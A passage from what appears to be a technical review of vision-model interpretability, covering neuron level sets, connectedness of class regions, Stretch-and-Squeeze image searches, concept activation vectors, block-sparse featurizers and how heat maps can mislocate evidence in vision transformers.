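For one pIT neuron, the search had arrived at a round, reddish-pink object. The level set at 80 per cent of the maximum response was a loop around the peak. Along this loop, the object kept roughly the same round shape while its colour went through the full range of hues. Photographs of an orange, a green apple and brown toast also activated the neuron, though less than the synthetic image did, which supports the idea that the neuron tolerated changes of colour.

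Every isolated peak on a two-dimensional map has loops around it, but this loop was unusual because the change along it could be described simply. Wang and Ponce found that most level sets had no such description, probably because a neuron that responds to several features can stay just as active when one weakens if another strengthens. For example, if a score is the sum of roundness and redness, a very round brown object can score the same as a less round red one, and no single word describes the change between them.

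### Whether the pieces are really separate

The finding that level sets fall into pieces depends on an assumption, stated by Wang and Ponce, that a search starting on a connected piece can reach every point of it. This assumption can fail. Suppose the images at level c form a single path from (0, 0) to (3, 0), up to (3, 1) and back to (−5, 1). A search that starts at (0, 0) and always increases its distance from there stops at (3, 1), 3.2 away, because the next step would bring it closer. A search from a random point can end at (−5, 1), which is 5.1 from (0, 0). The second distance is 1.6 times the first, about the same ratio as in the middle layers, although the path has no gap.

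A concept region can be connected even when the level set that bounds it really is in pieces. A flat ring, for example, is one piece but has separate inner and outer edges.

A more direct test is to look for a path between two images that never leaves the region. Finding one proves that the images are connected, at least at the points checked, but a failed search leaves the question open. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) proposed such a test for classes, in which a program draws a straight line between two images with the same predicted class. If the line leaves the class's region, the program moves the midpoint back into the region and repeats the procedure.

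*Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks* (Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar method to two synthetic images for the class "golf ball" in InceptionV1. One partly resembled a golf ball, while the other contained only a fine pattern with no visible object. The straight line between them passed through images outside the class, but moving one point on it gave a path of two straight segments along which the network still assigned "golf ball" a probability close to 1. An image that partly resembles an object and one that shows no object can therefore belong to the same connected region.

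#### Walking from a goose to a terrier

Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, tested how far a class extends by moving from one photograph towards another at right angles to the gradient of the class score. For example, if the gradient is (1, 1) and the direct route to the second photograph is (1, 0), the part of the route along the gradient is (0.5, 0.5). The program subtracts this part and moves along what remains, (0.5, −0.5). A small step in this direction barely changes the score, and the program then makes a small correction to restore any lost confidence.

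One walk started at a goose and ended at an image that looked like a Scottish terrier, but an ordinary ResNet50 still classified it as a goose with very high confidence. The researchers repeated this for about 1,000 starting images with five targets each. The final images typically differed from the target photographs by 0.008 per colour value on a scale from 0 to 1, or about two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. Confidence in the original class averaged 0.96 along the straight line from the starting image to the final one.

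For an adversarially trained ResNet50, the final images stayed further from their targets than for the ordinary network, at 0.029 per colour value. But across the triangles between a starting image and two final images, this network's confidence in the original class averaged 0.83, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary network. The network trained to resist small misleading changes was therefore also more tolerant of some large ones.

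These walks make it hard to describe a class by its edge in pixel space. If the goose region extends almost to a typical photograph of a terrier, an image from its far edge can look like nearly anything. Limiting the search to images that a generator can make avoids many such cases, but the edge found then depends on the generator as well as the network.

#### Loops, holes and the effect of dimension

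A region without gaps can still have a hole through it, like a doughnut. Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, tested for holes by joining four images of one predicted class into a loop and stretching a mesh across it. If the classifier gave a mesh point a different label, the program moved the point back into the class. This worked for all 6,000 loops (1,000 in each of six ImageNet classifiers), at a resolution of half a grey level per pixel.

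The procedure can detect a hole by failing to fill the loop around it. In an artificial region with a hole of known size, it detected the hole when the radius was at least half a grey level, but missed smaller holes. It checks only sample points, and a denser check of two meshes found the wrong label at 6 of 8,450 points. Swaminathan and Akgün also emphasize that an unfilled loop does not prove that a hole exists. In randomly initialized networks with adjusted scores, 643 of 1,520 loops remained unfilled within the allowed effort.

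Connectedness may have little to do with what a network has learned. Vrabel and colleagues also found connecting paths in an untrained network, and they conjecture that the number of dimensions is the cause. If the space of images were divided into small cubes, and each belonged to a region with probability 0.001 independently of the others, a cube in two dimensions would have four neighbours that share a side, and on average 0.004 of them would be in the region. In 150,528 dimensions, it would have 301,056 such neighbours, about 301 of them in the region, so a path would rarely reach a dead end. This remains a conjecture partly because neighbouring cubes are not independent in a real network.

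For some networks, connectedness follows from the architecture. *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions* (2018) proves that certain networks can produce only connected class regions if no hidden layer has more units than the input has values. ResNet50's first layer has 802,816 units (112 × 112 × 64), more than its input has values, so this result does not apply to it.

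The results for classes are compatible with Wang and Ponce's separate pieces. A class region contains every image for which the class scores highest, even narrowly, while a level set near a unit's peak contains only images that activate the unit strongly. The two-disc unit from the background section likewise has two separate regions at a high threshold and one at a low threshold. The paths and meshes can also pass through any part of pixel space, so they can connect two groups of natural-looking pictures through images that no camera would take. Whether a unit responds to two separate things therefore depends on the kind of image and the threshold, and anyone who claims that it does needs to specify both.

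### Stretch-and-Squeeze: choosing what may change

Any search for a distant image also depends on the measure of distance. Inverting the brightness of a photograph changes nearly every pixel, while turning a cup around may change fewer pixels but much more of what a late layer represents. Stretch-and-Squeeze, the method of Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, lets the researcher choose the stage of the network at which to measure distance. It works as follows:

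1. Choose a target unit and a reference image, which can be the unit's strongest image or a photograph. Record the unit's activation and the activation pattern of an earlier layer, or simply the pixels.
2. Generate 50 images from 50 codes of 4,096 numbers each.
3. For each image, measure the distance from the reference in the chosen layer, which should be large (stretch), and the difference in the target unit's activation, which should be small (squeeze).
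4. Rank the images by both measures.
5. Draw 50 new codes from a bell-shaped distribution that the program has shifted and reshaped towards the best 30 per cent.
6. Repeat for up to 500 rounds. Stop earlier if at least 90 per cent of the images activate the unit as strongly as the best of about 1.2 million photographs.

The ranking uses Pareto fronts, so it doesn't need a set trade-off between distance and activation. One image beats another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on one. The first front contains all images that no other image beats, the second contains those beaten only by images in the first, and so on.

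| Image | Distance from reference | Difference in activation | Front |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| D | 9 | 6 | 1 |

Image B beats C because it is further away and changes the activation less. No image beats A, B or D, so these three form the first front. Within a front, the program ranks images by how close their activation is to the reference, so the full order is A, B, D, C. Image D ranks above C, although it changes the activation more, because it is the most distant of the four.

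The search needs both objectives. When Tausani and colleagues used only the squeeze, it found images that activated the unit strongly but stayed close to the reference. When they used only the stretch, the images changed a lot but hardly activated the unit.

The search needs only the activations each image produces, not gradients, so it could in principle run on living neurons. Because electrodes record only a small part of a brain area, the researchers tested the search using 100 randomly chosen units from a layer of 200,704 to measure distance. It still found similar kinds of images.

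### What changes at each depth

Tausani and colleagues applied the method to 77 class units in an ordinary ResNet50 and an adversarially trained one. Stretching the pixels mainly changed luminance and contrast. Stretching a middle layer of the network mainly changed texture and colour, while stretching a late layer tended to change the object's pose or produce several objects. The method can therefore show separately which lighting, surfaces and viewpoints a class unit such as "cup" responds to.

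The changes in luminance follow partly from measuring distance in pixel space. In the adversarially trained network, the images were on average 271 away from their references. Dividing by about 388, the square root of the number of colour values in an image (150,528), gives a typical change of 0.70 per value on a scale from 0 to 1. A change this large across a whole picture requires many light areas to become dark or the reverse. The unit stayed active despite these changes, which is the useful finding.

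The descriptions are rough summaries. For example, stretching the pixels also changed the size of objects. As a more objective check, the researchers trained a classifier to tell from the finished images which of the three stages they had stretched. With a few dozen summary values per image, its accuracy was nearly perfect for the ordinary network and above 80 per cent for the adversarially trained one, compared with 33 per cent by chance. The three sets of images therefore differ systematically, although this does not test whether "texture" and "pose" are the best names for the differences.

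Vision transformers gave a less orderly result. Stretching the pixels again changed luminance, but the images from the middle and late layers looked much alike.

### Whether people recognize the images

Twenty-five people then tried to recognize images that the method had made from photographs in 12 categories, such as goldfish, candle and minibus. Each image appeared for 50 milliseconds, followed by a short blank and a noise pattern, and the participants chose one of the 12 categories. They also saw the original photographs and the strongest synthetic images for each class.

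People recognized the images made for the adversarially trained network more often overall than those made for the ordinary one. For the adversarially trained network, recognition was best when the method stretched the pixels and fell as it stretched deeper layers. But for the ordinary network, images from the late layer were the easiest to recognize, and recognition did not differ significantly between images from the pixels and the middle layer.

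The stretched images show that the adversarially trained network's classes match human ones less well away from the peak, particularly for changes in the late layer. The strongest images alone would have suggested a closer match, because participants recognized them about as well as photographs.

Tausani and colleagues gave the same task to 12 other networks, half of them adversarially trained. The table shows the percentage of images that these networks classified correctly, where chance is about 8 per cent.

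| Images made for | Stage stretched | Ordinary observers | Adversarially trained observers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet50 | Pixels | 39.7 | 22.4 |
| | Middle layer | 47.6 | 25.6 |
| | Late layer | 77.9 | 63.6 |
| Adversarially trained ResNet50 | Pixels | 84.3 | 93.6 |
| | Middle layer | 72.2 | 85.7 |
| | Late layer | 72.1 | 88.8 |

The rise for the ordinary network is large with both groups of observers. The fall for the adversarially trained network is smaller, occurs mostly between the pixels and the middle layer, and depends on the type of training. This network was trained to resist changes with a limited total size (the square root of the summed squares). For a network trained against changes with a limit on each colour value, recognition by similarly trained networks stayed high or rose with depth. The results therefore do not support a general rule that adversarial training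 makes changes in late layers harder to recognize.

The late-layer result for the ordinary network also differs from the result for metamers, which other networks recognized only 12 to 31 per cent of the time in the same comparison. Tausani and colleagues attribute this to the searches' opposite aims, since Stretch-and-Squeeze moves as far from the reference as it can. The generator is probably another reason, because it was trained on natural pictures and produced every stretched image, while the metamers had no image prior. The researchers note that their images lacked the fine patterns typical of ordinary networks.

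### Lost activation and unfinished searches

Many of the images that Tausani and colleagues call invariant did not preserve the unit's activation. For the 77 class units of the adversarially trained network, stretching the pixels reduced activation by an average of 34 per cent relative to the strongest image, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. The Pareto ranking allows this because an image with lower activation can still rank highly if its distance is greater.

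The loss of activation is less severe than it sounds, because the synthetic references activate the units extremely strongly. Most of the stretched images still produced activations in the top 0.1 per cent of those for photographs. They also kept much more activation than the most extreme rotations, shifts and changes of size, even though those moved the images less far in pixel space. The stretched images clearly belong to the concept region if the threshold is about two thirds of the peak. But if darkening a cup reduces the activation by a third, the unit is tolerant of darkness, not invariant to it. A search that rejected every image below, for example, 95 per cent of the reference activation would show which changes leave the unit's activation nearly constant.

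Comparisons between depths are also complicated because the searches lost different amounts of activation. In the ordinary network, 87 per cent of the searches that stretched the pixels reached the limit of 500 rounds without meeting the stopping rule, compared with 6 per cent for the late layer. The unfinished pixel searches ended at an average of 77 per cent of the activation of the best photograph, while the unfinished late-layer searches reached 96 per cent. Some of the pixel images may therefore have been hard to recognize because they activated the unit less. Lower activation cannot explain the trend in the adversarially trained network, where the pixel searches also ended with lower activation but gave the most recognizable images.

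The images also sample the edge unevenly. For one unit that detects chickadees, a small North American bird, the researchers generated 500 images per stage and estimated that each set varied in roughly 10 to 30 independent ways. This low estimate describes the distant images that the search tends to find, and 500 samples are too few to reveal all 4,095 dimensions of a level set in the space of codes.

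### What the generator leaves out

A search of this kind can find only images that its generator can make. Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, measured how much this matters by using the same neurons to guide searches through two generators. DeePSim, the type of generator used in the level-set study and in Stretch-and-Squeeze, tends to produce textures without complete objects, while BigGAN produces realistic pictures of objects.

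In V1, all ten searches with DeePSim raised the firing rate significantly, but none of the ten with BigGAN did. In the posterior inferotemporal cortex, the two generators succeeded about equally often, in 67 and 65 of 106 searches, but the resulting images could still look very different. For one site there, DeePSim produced a brown curved surface and BigGAN produced a bird-like creature on grass, and both images evoked similar firing rates. The bird's neck had a curved edge like that of the brown surface. A researcher who used only BigGAN might have concluded that the site responded to birds.

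The edge also depends on the generator. If a generator always draws a cup with a handle, the search cannot show that the unit also responds to cups without one. Tausani and colleagues chose the less realistic generator because a more realistic one might add photographic detail that units in early and middle layers do not represent. Repeating a search with a second generator would show which parts of the edge depend on the choice of generator.

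The starting point needs a similar check, because the search may not have reached a peak from which to measure distances. In experiments with BigGAN, Wang and Ponce varied the search's final image along 10 to 20 directions and measured the response. After searches that raised the firing rate strongly, 52 per cent of the directions that affected the neuron gave a bell-shaped curve and 12 per cent a steady slope. After weak searches, the figures were 25 and 36 per cent. A steady slope means images that excite the neuron more lie further along that direction, so a researcher who measures the concept's extent from there will find an edge on one side and miss the peak on the other.

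## What shape a concept has inside the network

The peak and the edge of a concept both depend on the concept score, and nearly every score so far has been a weighted sum of a layer's units. A weighted sum treats the concept as a direction in activation space, so a pattern further along that direction always means more of the concept. A concept may instead fill a subspace of several dimensions, where the distance from zero gives the concept's strength and the position gives its variety, such as the angle of a curve. It may also be a bounded region, which would limit how strongly any image can show it. The shape matters for synthesis because a single direction is a poor search target for a concept with many equally strong versions.

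### Fitting a direction to a named concept

SAEs find directions without labels. A concept activation vector (CAV), which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, is a direction for a concept that a person has chosen in advance, such as "car". A researcher collects images with and without cars, records the activation pattern z of each image at one layer, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups. The classifier computes

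v · z + b,

which is a weighted sum of the units plus a constant, and answers "car" when the result is positive. The CAV is v, scaled to a length of 1.

A vector can perfectly separate car photographs from other photographs without representing cars. Suppose a layer has one unit for car parts and one for roads, and every car photograph gives (1, 1) while every other photograph gives (0, 0). The vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71) all separate the two groups. A classifier that maximizes the gap between the groups uses the last one, so half of its "car" score comes from the road unit.

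Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, examined this problem in a late layer of ResNet50. They fitted CAVs for 148 kinds of object, each using 50 images with the object and 50 without it. For every concept, the two sets of training images could be separated perfectly, because the layer has far more units than there were images. Many different vectors could therefore separate the same images.

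The researchers then trained a second vector for each concept, using only pictures without the object. For "horse", they ran the first classifier on pictures without horses and collected 50 that it wrongly labelled "horse". They trained a new classifier to separate these mistakes from other pictures without horses. Averaged over all concepts, the second vectors detected the object in new images with 74 per cent accuracy, compared with 81 per cent for the ordinary CAVs and 50 per cent by chance. The mean cosine similarity between the two vectors for a concept was 0.62. The CAVs for "sink" and "toilet", which share a setting, had a similarity of only 0.44.

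High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a CAV represents its concept. The experiment does not show how much of the shared part is background, since a picture mistaken for a horse may show a cow, whose legs and coat resemble a horse's.

Replacing the test images' backgrounds gives a more specific answer. The table compares ordinary CAVs with segmentation CAVs, which Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained on object outlines so that the evidence would come from the positions the object covers. The pooled versions give a channel the same weight at every position. The last column shows the share of the positive evidence that came from the object itself. All figures are percentages.

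| Vector | Accuracy, original background | Accuracy, random background | Evidence on the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CAV | 82.9 | 55.1 | 16.1 |
| Ordinary CAV, pooled | 84.8 | 57.1 | 18.6 |
| Segmentation CAV | 63.3 | 59.0 | 23.1 |
| Segmentation CAV, pooled | 72.8 | 60.7 | 22.5 |

The ordinary CAV fell almost to chance. Pasting may have caused part of the drop, because it produces pictures unlike the training images, but even the best vector reached only 60.7 per cent.

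Robustness, the third measure, reflects how little the score changes when the researchers flip an image, remove its colour, add noise or replace its background. If Δz is the resulting change in the activation pattern, robustness is 1 minus the average of |v · Δz| / ‖Δz‖. With new backgrounds, the ordinary CAV scored 0.938 and the segmentation CAV 0.990. These scores are less impressive than they look, because in a space with so many dimensions a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given change and would also score close to 1.

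The CAVs partly capture their concepts. Moving activations along the "dog" vector raised the probability of dog breeds about 70 per cent of the time. For most other classes, the probability rose close to 50 per cent of the time, as expected for an irrelevant concept.

### What synthetic images add

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also synthesized images for the vectors, using the search with random shifts and rotations from *Feature Visualization*. The image for the ordinary "car" CAV contained vegetation and pieces of road, and so did the image for the vector trained on false alarms. They then subtracted the shared part:

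v_new = v − (v_false · v) v_false.

At a cosine similarity of 0.62, this removes 0.62² ≈ 38 per cent of the vector's squared length. The road and vegetation were much less prominent in the image for the remaining "car" vector. Segmentation CAVs gave a similar improvement, with less water around boats and less grass or hay around horses.

The synthetic images thus show a problem that the accuracy figures do not, and they suggest which accompanying feature to test. Photographs were less useful for this, probably because a photograph of a car on a road contains the road whether or not the vector responds to it. But the synthetic images did not make every cue obvious. The vectors for "building" often depended on the upper corners of the picture, perhaps as a sign of sky, and this was obvious only from maps of where the evidence lay. The random shifts in the search may have weakened this cue in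 the synthetic images, because they work against any detail tied to a fixed position.

### Using the border between two concepts

A CAV can rotate quite far before it starts to misclassify images. Walker (2024), in *Concept Boundary Vectors*, narrows the choice by fitting the vector to the border between two concepts:

1. Record the activation patterns of both concepts, for example the handwritten digits 0 and 8.
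2. Pair patterns with their nearest neighbours from the other concept, using only patterns that are themselves the nearest neighbour of something on the other side. This selects patterns that face the border.
3. Subtract the 8 from the 0 in each pair and scale the difference to length 1, which gives an arrow across the border.
4. Find the vector that is most similar to all the arrows.

With the two arrows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the resulting vector points midway between them, along (0.89, 0.45). Rotating it even slightly reduces its similarity to the arrows, even while it still separates the two digits.

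Nearest pairs could also help separate a concept from the features that accompany it. In the car example, a road with a car, (1, 1), and an empty road, (0, 1), would form a close pair, and the arrow from the empty road to the road with a car is (1, 0), which has no road component. This works only if the collection contains empty roads, and Walker's experiments did not include such a case.

The main tests used a small convolutional network trained on handwritten digits. Walker fitted both kinds of vector for every ordered pair of digits, in a layer of 64 units. A step along the boundary vector almost always raised the target digit's score and lowered the other digit's score more than a step along the CAV did. Boundary vectors also added up more consistently than CAVs. The vectors for two successive changes of digit usually summed to roughly the vector for the whole change. Turning a 0 into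 a 2 took a smaller change along the boundary vector than along the CAV, even for patterns far from the border.

These results favour boundary vectors, but the setting was easy. The concepts were the network's own classes, and the layer came just before the output layer, whose weights already indicate which directions raise a digit's score.

The synthetic images separated the two methods less clearly. Walker searched for the small change to an 8 that would move its activations furthest towards the digit 0. For both vectors, the change was concentrated in the centre, where an 8 has strokes that a 0 lacks. When the search only had to make the network classify a 0 as a 2, the altered picture still looked largely like the original. Such a picture confirms that the vector affects the classification, but it reveals little about how the network represents a 2.

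In a vision transformer, later layers had fewer border pairs, which makes overfitting more likely, but Walker found that the vectors still worked there. A boundary vector is still a single direction, so it cannot follow a curved border. Both kinds of vector tended to affect the scores less where the border was more complex.

### How an SAE splits a rotating curve

No single direction in the network's activations represents a curve at every angle. Suppose two units respond to a curve at angle θ with the pattern (cos θ, sin θ). As the curve rotates through a full turn, the pattern moves around a circle of radius 1. Scoring the pattern along the direction (1, 0) gives a high score only near 0°, and gives curves at 60° and −60° the same score of 0.5.

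An SAE needs several features to describe the whole circle. If six decoder vectors of length 1 lie 60° apart, a curve at 20° activates the 0° feature at 0.74 and the 60° feature at 0.39, and the decoder restores the pattern exactly. Training penalizes total activation, which favours using even more features. For a curve midway between two neighbouring features, the total is 2 with three features, 1.15 with six and 1.04 with twelve. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) calls this tiling and finds it in a language model, where separate SAE features cover different values of one concept. A synthetic image for one of these features would correctly show a curve at one angle, but a viewer might not realize that the other angles belong to the same concept.

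In InceptionV1, for example, Cammarata and colleagues described a group of early-layer units that each respond to curves at a particular angle, with gaps between those angles. Gorton later found SAE features that filled most of the gaps, again with one feature for each narrow range of angles.

### Block-sparse featurizers

In *Structuring Sparsity* (2026), Fel, Jacobs and colleagues propose a replacement for the SAE called the block-sparse featurizer. They developed it at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks. It arranges its numbers in blocks, for example of three. For each activation pattern, it treats every block as a vector, keeps the k longest vectors and sets the others to zero. The numbers in a surviving block can take any values, including negative ones. The decoder then adds up the contributions of the surviving blocks to approximate the original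 pattern. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the numbers in a block must switch on together, or the block would break up into ordinary features.

In the example with two units, one block can represent the whole circle. The vector formed by the two activations has length √(cos²θ + sin²θ) = 1 at every angle, so its length indicates that a curve is present and its position on the circle indicates the curve's angle.

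The researchers trained such a featurizer on InceptionV1 with 16 numbers per block and gave it synthetic curves at every angle. A single block stayed active throughout, and its contribution followed a closed loop. They split this loop into harmonics, components that repeat once, twice, three times and so on during a full turn. The first three accounted for 59, 18 and 12 per cent of the variance. The second harmonic is the same for a curve and its 180° rotation, which may explain why some known units respond to both. Any closed loop can be written as a sum of harmonics, but in this one just three cover 89 per cent of the variance.

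#### Evidence that blocks fit better than directions

In artificial data made by adding together points from known lines, circles, spheres and similar shapes, single blocks recovered 93 to 97 per cent of the variance of each shape's contribution. An ordinary SAE recovered about 53 per cent. The data matched the assumptions behind the blocks, so this confirms that the method works when those assumptions hold.

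The true concepts in DINOv3 are unknown, so *Structuring Sparsity* compares how many bits each method needs to describe an activation pattern. Much of the saving from using blocks comes from needing fewer bits to specify which parts are active. Choosing 2 of 1,000 blocks takes about 19 bits, while choosing 6 of 3,000 separate features takes about 60. Larger blocks leave less error but need more numbers to describe the activity within them. Blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest descriptions, which were shorter than the SAE's at every setting tested.

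The blocks also used few of their available dimensions, as measured by stable rank. Stable rank is the sum of the squared values divided by the largest such sum along any one direction. A block whose squared values sum to 4, 4 and 1 along three perpendicular directions has a stable rank of 9/4 = 2.25. Even with 16 numbers per block, the average stable rank settled near 3.

That figure may overstate the dimension of a concept, because a block can also collect unrelated concepts. In artificial data, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, found blocks that each explained up to three separate straight-line features. They also found the opposite error, in which some curved features were split between two blocks even when there were as many blocks as features. Each feature was captured by a single block in at least one of ten training runs, so the split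 results from training rather than from the feature itself.

In Jerpelea and Ananthram's tests, blocks still beat the SAE, with an average recovery of 0.77 compared with 0.36. Grouping the SAE's features after training raised its score to 0.65, or 0.59 when some features tended to occur together. But in DINOv3 and CLIP, most features were spread over several blocks, and they had to remove quite a few at once to see an effect. So a single block doesn't reliably correspond to one concept, although it usually comes closer than a single SAE feature.

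#### Synthetic images inside a block

With a block, researchers can search for an image that matches a chosen point instead of a maximum. Fel and colleagues found a block in DINOv3 that was active for both cabbage and cauliflower. They selected points along paths through its activations and used MACO to synthesize an image for each. The images changed gradually from leafy cabbage to cauliflower florets, as did photographs from the same parts of the block.

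This shows much more of the concept than one image would. The gradual change alone doesn't prove that cabbage and cauliflower form one concept, since nearby targets tend to give similar images on any path. Adding the SAE features for corn and triumphal arches also produced a clear image. A useful control would be a path of the same length between two unrelated features. If many photographs match the middle points of the cabbage path but few match those of the control path, the block reflects a real continuum in natural images.

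Fel and colleagues also fixed the position within a block while Stable Diffusion XL generated a picture. Different positions in a "pretzel" block produced pretzels with different twists and knots, so the positions affect the generator's output. However, the examples don't include a quantitative comparison with SAE features.

In another result, the length of one DINOv3 block tracked the amount of sunlight on twelve rendered objects, regardless of the object. This is weaker evidence for subspaces than it seems, because brightness is a single quantity and a single direction might track it equally well.

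### Concepts as bounded regions

In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) began by treating concepts as directions and trained an SAE with 32,000 features on DINOv2. The patterns they found fit poorly with a large set of nearly perpendicular directions. Some features formed tight clusters, and others came in opposite pairs, such as white shirts and black shirts. The patch tokens of a single image also lay close to a connected, low-dimensional surface, even after the researchers removed positional information.

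The Minkowski Representation Hypothesis is that an activation pattern is a sum of points, one from each of a few convex regions. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Each region has landmarks at its corners, and every point in it is a weighted average of them, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. For example, suppose the animal region has the landmarks rabbit (4, 0) and cat (0, 4), and the colour region includes the landmark brown (1, 1). A brown animal halfway between a rabbit and a cat then gives (2, 2) + (1, 1) = (3, 3). The weight of "rabbit" cannot exceed 1, so no image is more rabbit-like than the landmark. The hypothesis is named after the Minkowski sum, which adds every point in one set to every point in another.

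The theoretical argument comes from self-attention. An attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors, with positive weights that add up to 1, so its output lies in a convex region whose corners are among those vectors. The layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so its output is a sum of points from convex regions. But the vectors come from the image, so the corners differ from one image to another. The argument therefore does not establish that DINOv2 has landmarks, such as "rabbit", that are the same for all images.

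*Into the Rabbit Hull* offers three preliminary tests and describes the results as compatible evidence, not proof:

- **Paths between tokens:** A straight line between two tokens soon left the area where real tokens lie, while a path through neighbouring tokens stayed close to it. This is awkward for the hypothesis, because a sum of convex regions is itself convex and should contain the straight line. Real tokens may fill only part of it, but a curved surface would explain the result just as well.
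- **Few landmarks:** About ten landmarks per image reconstructed the tokens at least as well as the SAE did. The landmarks had an advantage, since the method could fit them to each image, while the SAE used one set of features for all images.
- **Groups:** Landmarks tended to be active in groups, as they should if each group belongs to one region. Features that merely occur together could produce the same pattern.

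Even if the hypothesis is true, the regions would not be easy to find, because different sets of regions can have the same sum. For instance, a regular hexagon is the sum of two triangles pointing in opposite directions, and also of three line segments. Fel and colleagues suggest using attention weights and earlier layers to decide between such alternatives.

### Telling the views apart

Each view leads to a different search and a different set of images.

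| View | Target | Expected images |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | The highest weighted sum | One pattern that becomes more pronounced as the score rises |
| Subspace | Chosen points at the same distance from zero | Different versions of equal strength, such as curves at many angles |
| Region | Landmarks and mixtures of them | A typical example at each landmark, blends in between, and no clearer example beyond |

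If the subspace view is right, maximizing a block's length would be a mistake, because the search would return a curve at only one angle, determined by the starting image. The search on the unit with two discs likewise returned only one peak.

A good way to test for a direction is to vary one property in rendered images and track the activations. If they move along a straight line, a direction is enough to describe that property. In InceptionV1, the activations for rotating curves form a loop, so a direction is not enough for angle. The loop fits both a subspace and a region, because a ring of landmarks joined by short straight edges looks much like a circle. Both views can also be right, since a bounded region can lie inside a subspace. In the cabbage block, mixtures of just two landmarks would lie on a straight segment, so a clear bend between cabbage and cauliflower would be evidence against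 that simple version of the region view.

If a concept is a direction, its effect should keep growing as the activation is pushed beyond its natural range, but if it is a region, the effect should level off at a landmark. *Into the Rabbit Hull* notes that the effects of steering with SAE features often level off or reverse. Later layers can also cause this, because a class probability cannot exceed 1, so it is better to measure how far an image can push the activation in the layer itself. Synthetic images pushed the "diagonal composition" feature in Stable Diffusion far beyond its normal maximum, so any landmark in that direction must lie well outside the range of ordinary pictures.

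## Which part of an image sets off a concept

The synthetic image for a "car" vector can contain pieces of road, but it does not show whether the road in a particular photograph raised the score. To find which area of a photograph activates a concept, researchers usually start with the activation map, a grid of values that they enlarge to the size of the photograph and overlay as a heat map.

### Heat maps and collections of patches

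PatchSAE, Lim and colleagues' SAE for CLIP, gives every feature an activation at every patch token. To display a feature, they multiply each patch of the image by the feature's activation there, so the patches where it is inactive go dark. In two pictures of hens in different styles, one feature highlighted the bird in both, while others, such as those for yellow and for nets, were active in only one.

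Researchers can use the same activations to collect small patches from many images. *D-Scope* (2026), which studies a transformer that generates images, finds the position in each image where a feature is most active, then keeps the patches with the highest activations across all images. Because each image contributes only one patch, a single picture with a repeated pattern cannot fill the collection.

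Patches can reveal what is hard to see in whole photographs. For *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), researchers annotated about 6,600 SAE features from three vision transformers. They found the features much easier to interpret when the display included the most active patch and class as well as the image. One feature in the first layer responds to an L-shaped corner only when the corner fits within one patch. A few layers later, another feature responds to the foreheads of many animals, which requires information from a wider area.

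Heat maps also depend on how researchers process the activations. In *CFM*, Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026) smoothed CLIP's patch tokens by averaging those that a second network, DINO, represents similarly, then trained an SAE on the result. Their features scored 0.465 on a measure of how consistent the highlighted content is across images, compared with about 0.30 for PatchSAE. The maps are easier to read, but the outline of a highlighted area partly reflects how DINO groups the patches, not just CLIP's activations.

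### Why the most active square may not hold the evidence

Self-attention moves information between positions, so a heat map can be brightest away from the part of the image that caused the activation. Suppose a feature has a value of 10 on the token for a square with spilled pills and 0 on the tokens for floor and wall. In the next layer, the floor token takes 80 per cent of its new value from the pills token, and the pills token takes 90 per cent of its new value from the wall token. The floor now has a value of 8 and the pills have 1, although all of the activation came from the pills. Real transformers also add each token's old value back, which makes a swap this complete less likely in one layer, but the information can still move over several layers.

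Some background patches regularly take on information about the whole image. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) examined patch tokens whose vectors are unusually long. A classifier given only one of these tokens identified the image much more accurately than one given an ordinary patch token, even though the long tokens had lost information about their own patches. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) notes that the long tokens tend to appear in uniform background areas and traces them to a small set of units. *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* (2026) investigates whether this happens because the class token passes information about the whole image back to the patches.

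*Beyond Semantics* measures how strongly a feature's position depends on context. The researchers take two crops of the same photograph, offset from each other by one square horizontally and vertically. For CLIP-B/16, which uses a 14 × 14 grid, the crops share 13 × 13 squares with identical pixels. A feature that responds to local content should be active on the same shared squares in both crops. The score is the average distance the activation must move to turn one crop's activation map into the other's, divided by the diagonal of the shared grid.

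In a larger CLIP network with a 24 × 24 grid, one feature scored 0.017 and another 0.322. The grid's diagonal is 23 × √2 ≈ 32.5 squares, so the first feature's activation moved by about half a square and the second's by more than ten. In CLIP-B/16, 7,247 of 24,576 features (29 per cent) scored above 0.14, a shift of about 2.6 squares. The researchers chose this threshold from the shape of the distribution and calculated each score from only five images. As a group, the features above the threshold were about 50 times as active on the unusually long tokens as on the others, which supports the idea that these features carry information about the whole image.

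A feature can also consistently activate outside the part of the image that triggers it. For ImageNet classes such as rabbit, fox and cat, *Into the Rabbit Hull* found that one of the three most important concepts in DINOv2 was active around the animal but not on it. When the researchers masked the animal, the activation disappeared. They call these "Elsewhere" concepts and warn that heat maps of them can falsely suggest that a classifier relies on the background.

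### Tracing an activation back to the image

Han and colleagues developed Causal Feature Explanation (CaFE) to find the squares that drive an SAE feature:

1. Run the network on an image I and choose a position where feature k is active, usually the one with the highest activation.
2. Use an attribution method to trace this activation z_k back through the SAE encoder and the layers of the transformer.
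3. Give each input square p a score A(p | z_k, I) for its contribution to the activation.

The resulting map is their estimate of the effective receptive field:

ERF_k(I) = {(p, A(p | z_k, I)) : p ∈ I}.

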